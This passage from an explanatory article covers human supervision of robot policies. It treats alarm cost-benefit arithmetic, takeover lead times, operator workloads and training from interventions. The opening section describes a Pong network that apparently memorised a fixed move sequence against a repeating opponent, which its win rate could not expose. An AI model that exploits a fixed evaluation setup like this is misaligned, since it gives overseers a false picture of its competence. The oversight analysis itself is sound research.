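The network that ignored the ball is harder to judge. It often won with a shot the opponent could not return, and Greydanus and colleagues first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The saliency maps suggested a fixed sequence of moves instead, and the ball became salient only after the winning shot.

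Such a sequence works only while everything else repeats. An opponent that moved differently would return the ball to a different place, and the memorized moves would no longer fit. The win rate can't reveal this weakness, because every game is against the same opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, a 2021 study, a network trained against an opponent that always followed the ball did no better than random moves when it played a person or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time. That network probably relied on the opponent's paddle, so its failure doesn't confirm the explanation for the 2018 network.

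The ball may also be missing from the map for a more harmless reason. The 2018 network had a memory of earlier frames, and the saliency method blurred only the current one, so the network's memory may already have held enough information to predict the ball's path. Playing the network against a different opponent would directly test whether it is fragile.

When a robot's attention looks strange in a successful run, it is usually right to let the run finish, mark it and test the policy later under changed conditions. If the robot attends to the edge of the table while picking up a cup, for example, the test should include moving the cup. During the run, however, the supervisor doesn't yet know whether the robot will fail. Whether to step in depends on how often odd maps precede failures, and on how harmful it would be to interrupt a good run or let a failing one continue.

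### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a monitor divides runs into windows of equal length, and 5% of windows end in failure. Suppose also that its alarm sounds in 80% of those windows and in 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 windows, 50 end in failure and 950 don't, so the monitor gives 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. About 30% of the alarms are correct (40 out of 135).

If the supervisor steps in at every alarm, and this always prevents the failure, 135 interruptions prevent 40 failures, or about 3.4 interruptions per failure. Stepping in is therefore worthwhile only if a failure is more than about 3.4 times as bad as an interruption.

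When failures are rarer, there are fewer to catch but slightly more false alarms:

| Windows that end in failure (illustrative) | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms correct | A failure must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% | 3.4 interruptions |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% | 13.4 interruptions |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 126 interruptions |

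If a spilled cup takes ten minutes to clean up and an interruption takes one, stepping in is worthwhile at a failure rate of 5% but not at 1%. At 1%, cleanup would have to take more than 13.4 times as long as the interruption. Catching every failure would lower that ratio only to 10.9, while reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of normal windows would lower it to 2.2. In ThirdEye's driving tests, between 24% and 44% of alarms were correct, but those drives contained many failures, so the share may be lower in everyday use.

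The calculation also assumes that stepping in always works. More generally, it pays when

cost of failure / cost of interruption > 1 / (p × s)

where p is the share of alarms that are correct and s is the share of those failures that stepping in prevents. If s is one half, every break-even point in the table doubles.

People's help varies in quality. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Each person could step in once per scenario by giving the robot a new waypoint, and the researchers then ran the simulation forward. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people and were about as confident as the experts, but the robot didn't explore significantly more area with their help than alone. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than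 with human help. The study had only five experts, but it suggests that earlier warnings from attention maps could make novices step in sooner without making their help any better.

Stepping in can even cause a failure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a driverless Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. With robot hands, the switch to human control is itself a risk. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at takeover can make the hand jump to a different posture and perform worse afterwards.

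### Choosing a response

A supervisor has milder options than taking over. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a safety monitor for robots that work alongside people, chooses among continuing, reducing speed, a protective stop and an emergency stop. As the risk rises, it rules out the milder responses. For an attention alarm, which will often be false, the supervisor can start with the mildest response that leaves enough time for a stronger one:

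- **Watch more closely.** This costs a few seconds of attention. The supervisor checks whether the arm is also heading for the wrong object.
- **Slow down.** At half speed, an arm takes twice as long to reach the wrong object. Slowing down doesn't help if a cup is already slipping from the gripper.
- **Pause.** This gives the supervisor time to think, provided that standing still is safe. It usually is for an arm above a table, but not for a car in a traffic lane.
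- **Take over.** This can correct the mistake, but it needs the most time and a supervisor who understands the situation.

#### Lead time

Research on driving gives a rough idea of how much time a takeover needs. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, which excludes the time the driver then needs to steer to safety. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews an experiment in which drivers reacted faster with five seconds' notice than with seven, but drove better with seven. People in another experiment generally preferred an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and a request to take over 15 seconds before it.

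A three-second warning, like those in the ThirdEye tests, is therefore better suited to an automatic slowdown or pause than to a takeover at full speed. Remote operation of driverless cars already tends to work this way. According to the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the car alerts the operator while it moves to a safe state, and the operator usually takes over once it has stopped. The operator then doesn't have to react quickly, and transmission delays are less dangerous. The average one-way delays that companies reported to Senator Markey's office ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and one company reported a worst case of 0.5 seconds.

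#### Number of robots

Someone supervising a single robot can watch its map, but many operators now supervise far more than one. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that one operator in Seoul can supervise more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three. Interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of the original number. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously. At these ratios, an automatic monitor would have to read the attention scores, and a person would see the map only after an alert, as a clue to what was wrong.

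Even alerts can overwhelm a person. With ten-second windows and the illustrative 5% failure rate, each robot would give a false alarm about every 105 seconds. Someone supervising 20 robots would get one about every five seconds.

The designer can instead start from the number of alerts a person can handle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the method ThriftyDAgger, which sets its thresholds this way, using earlier scores for how unfamiliar and how risky a situation is. If a person supervising 20 robots can handle one alert a minute, each robot can send one every 20 minutes, or one in 120 ten-second windows. Such a strict threshold will miss more failures, so the robots need to slow down or stop by themselves at scores too low to trigger an alert.

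| Response | Lead time needed | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | About 10 seconds or more | One or a few |
| Slow down | A few seconds, or less if automatic | Any number if automatic |
| Pause | About a second if automatic | Any number if automatic and standing still is safe |
| Take over | At least 5–7 seconds while moving; much less critical after a safe pause | One at a time |

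These limits are starting points, and a designer should measure how long the actual robot takes to stop and how long its supervisors take to respond.

Alerts are also more useful if they account for whether a person can help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes an alert system trained to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without help. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions. The learned system gave 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 for fixed rules such as "the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds". Of the learned alerts, 63% led to an intervention and measurable progress, compared with 47% of the fixed-rule alerts. The robot explored 678 square metres with learned alerts, 596 with fixed rules and 569 with no alerts. The system used movement and map data rather than attention, but a departure score could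 be added as an input.

### Turning interventions into training data

An intervention can also improve the policy. It shows what a person would do in a situation the policy's actions led to, which the original demonstrations may not have covered. The simplest approach, HG-DAgger, adds the person's corrective actions to the demonstrations and continues behaviour cloning.

Other methods learn from the decision to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two, Sirius and RLIF. Sirius treats takeovers as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot and reweights the recorded data accordingly. RLIF gives the policy a negative reward when the person steps in. *DexHiL* (2026) increases the share of corrections in a VLA model's training data. *Training in Deployment* (2026) labels data by whether the person or the policy produced each action.

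False alarms are a problem for methods such as RLIF. If a supervisor stops a good run because the map looks odd, RLIF would penalize the policy for correct actions. Enough of these stops could teach the policy to avoid good actions, so designers should check whether a stop was necessary before using it for training.

#### Correcting before the mistake

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, studied corrections made before the robot goes wrong, using a display of planned movement instead of attention. The operator wore a headset that drew the gripper's path for the next 1.5 seconds in the real workspace. If the path looked wrong, the operator took over. The policy kept making predictions during the takeover without controlling the robot, so each rejected plan could be paired with what the person did from the same position. Training then reduced

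preference loss = −log σ(β × (error on the rejected plan − error on the correction))

where each error measures how poorly the policy reproduces those movements, β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the correction over its own rejected plan.

With five correction episodes per condition, this method, called PHIL, reached an average success rate of 70.3% with one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary corrections. With the VLA model X-VLA, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. Early corrections were not enough by themselves. When the researchers used them for plain behaviour cloning, success rose on two tasks, stayed the same on one and fell from 48% to 40% on towel folding. With the preference loss, the same corrections raised success on towel folding to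 68%. Mixing early and late corrections helped behaviour cloning but reduced PHIL's success to between 0% and 20%. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large.

#### The supervisor's workload

Automatic takeover requests can reduce the time people spend in control. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) built a monitor that compares the camera images and planned movements with those from successful runs. It hands control to a person when they no longer match and takes it back when they match again. Two rounds of retraining raised average success on seven two-armed tasks from 30.9% to 80.0%, with 123 seconds of human control per task. When people decided when to take over and hand back, success reached 68.6% with 180 seconds. Tang and Zhi suggest that people often kept control longer than necessary, which added many movements the policy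 had already mastered to the training data.

The monitor also gave no false alarms in ten normal runs of one task, while versions of two older methods gave false alarms in eight and nine. Ten runs are too few to rule out a true false alarm rate of one in four for the monitor.

Supervisors also have work to do when they are not controlling the robot. In the experiments for *Q-OIL*, the supervisor had to rearrange the objects and the robot by hand before every episode. *UniIntervene++* notes that in most systems, people must monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. Sharing the work can help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a nursing robot, with one person near the robot and the other remote. When a system divided the work of resolving the robot's failures between them, they finished sooner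 and resolved more failures within the time limit.

### Recording a hunch so that someone can test it

A supervisor may come to suspect that attention on the kettle means the robot is about to grasp it. To test this later, the team needs a record of what the supervisor expected before the outcome was clear:

| What to record | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Policy version and source of the map | Version 12; action tokens, layer 12, head 3 |
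| Task phase and departure | Reach; 41% of attention on the kettle, usually 5% |
| Supervisor's prediction | "It will grasp the kettle" |
| Response | Paused 1.2 seconds after the alarm |
| Policy's plan at that moment | Path ends at the kettle |
| First wrong movement | 0.8 seconds after the alarm |

The team should also store the camera frames, the robot's sensor readings, any random noise the policy started from and the raw attention weights. Nobody can try another layer or run a covering test with only a screenshot of the heatmap. If the team words the hunch using Atrey and colleagues' template, someone can test it by moving the kettle.

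The team should also record uneventful runs, including those in which the supervisor ignored an odd map, because it can't calculate how often the hunch is wrong without them. To track the workload, the team can measure the share of operation done by a person and the number of emergency interventions per 100 metres, as *AURA* (2026) does in its study of sidewalk robots. It should also count the time spent watching and resetting.

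When a person steps in, nobody sees whether the robot would have failed. A simulator can supply some of these missing outcomes. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* replayed 40 simulated situations with and without human help, and found that the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. With a real robot and a harmless task, the team can leave a random selection of alarms unanswered. If 12 of 40 such alarms end in failure, about 30% of alarms are correct, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Even if stepping in always works, the break-even point could be anywhere between about 2.2 and 5.5 interruptions per failure, so the team would need more unanswered alarms to settle a close decision.
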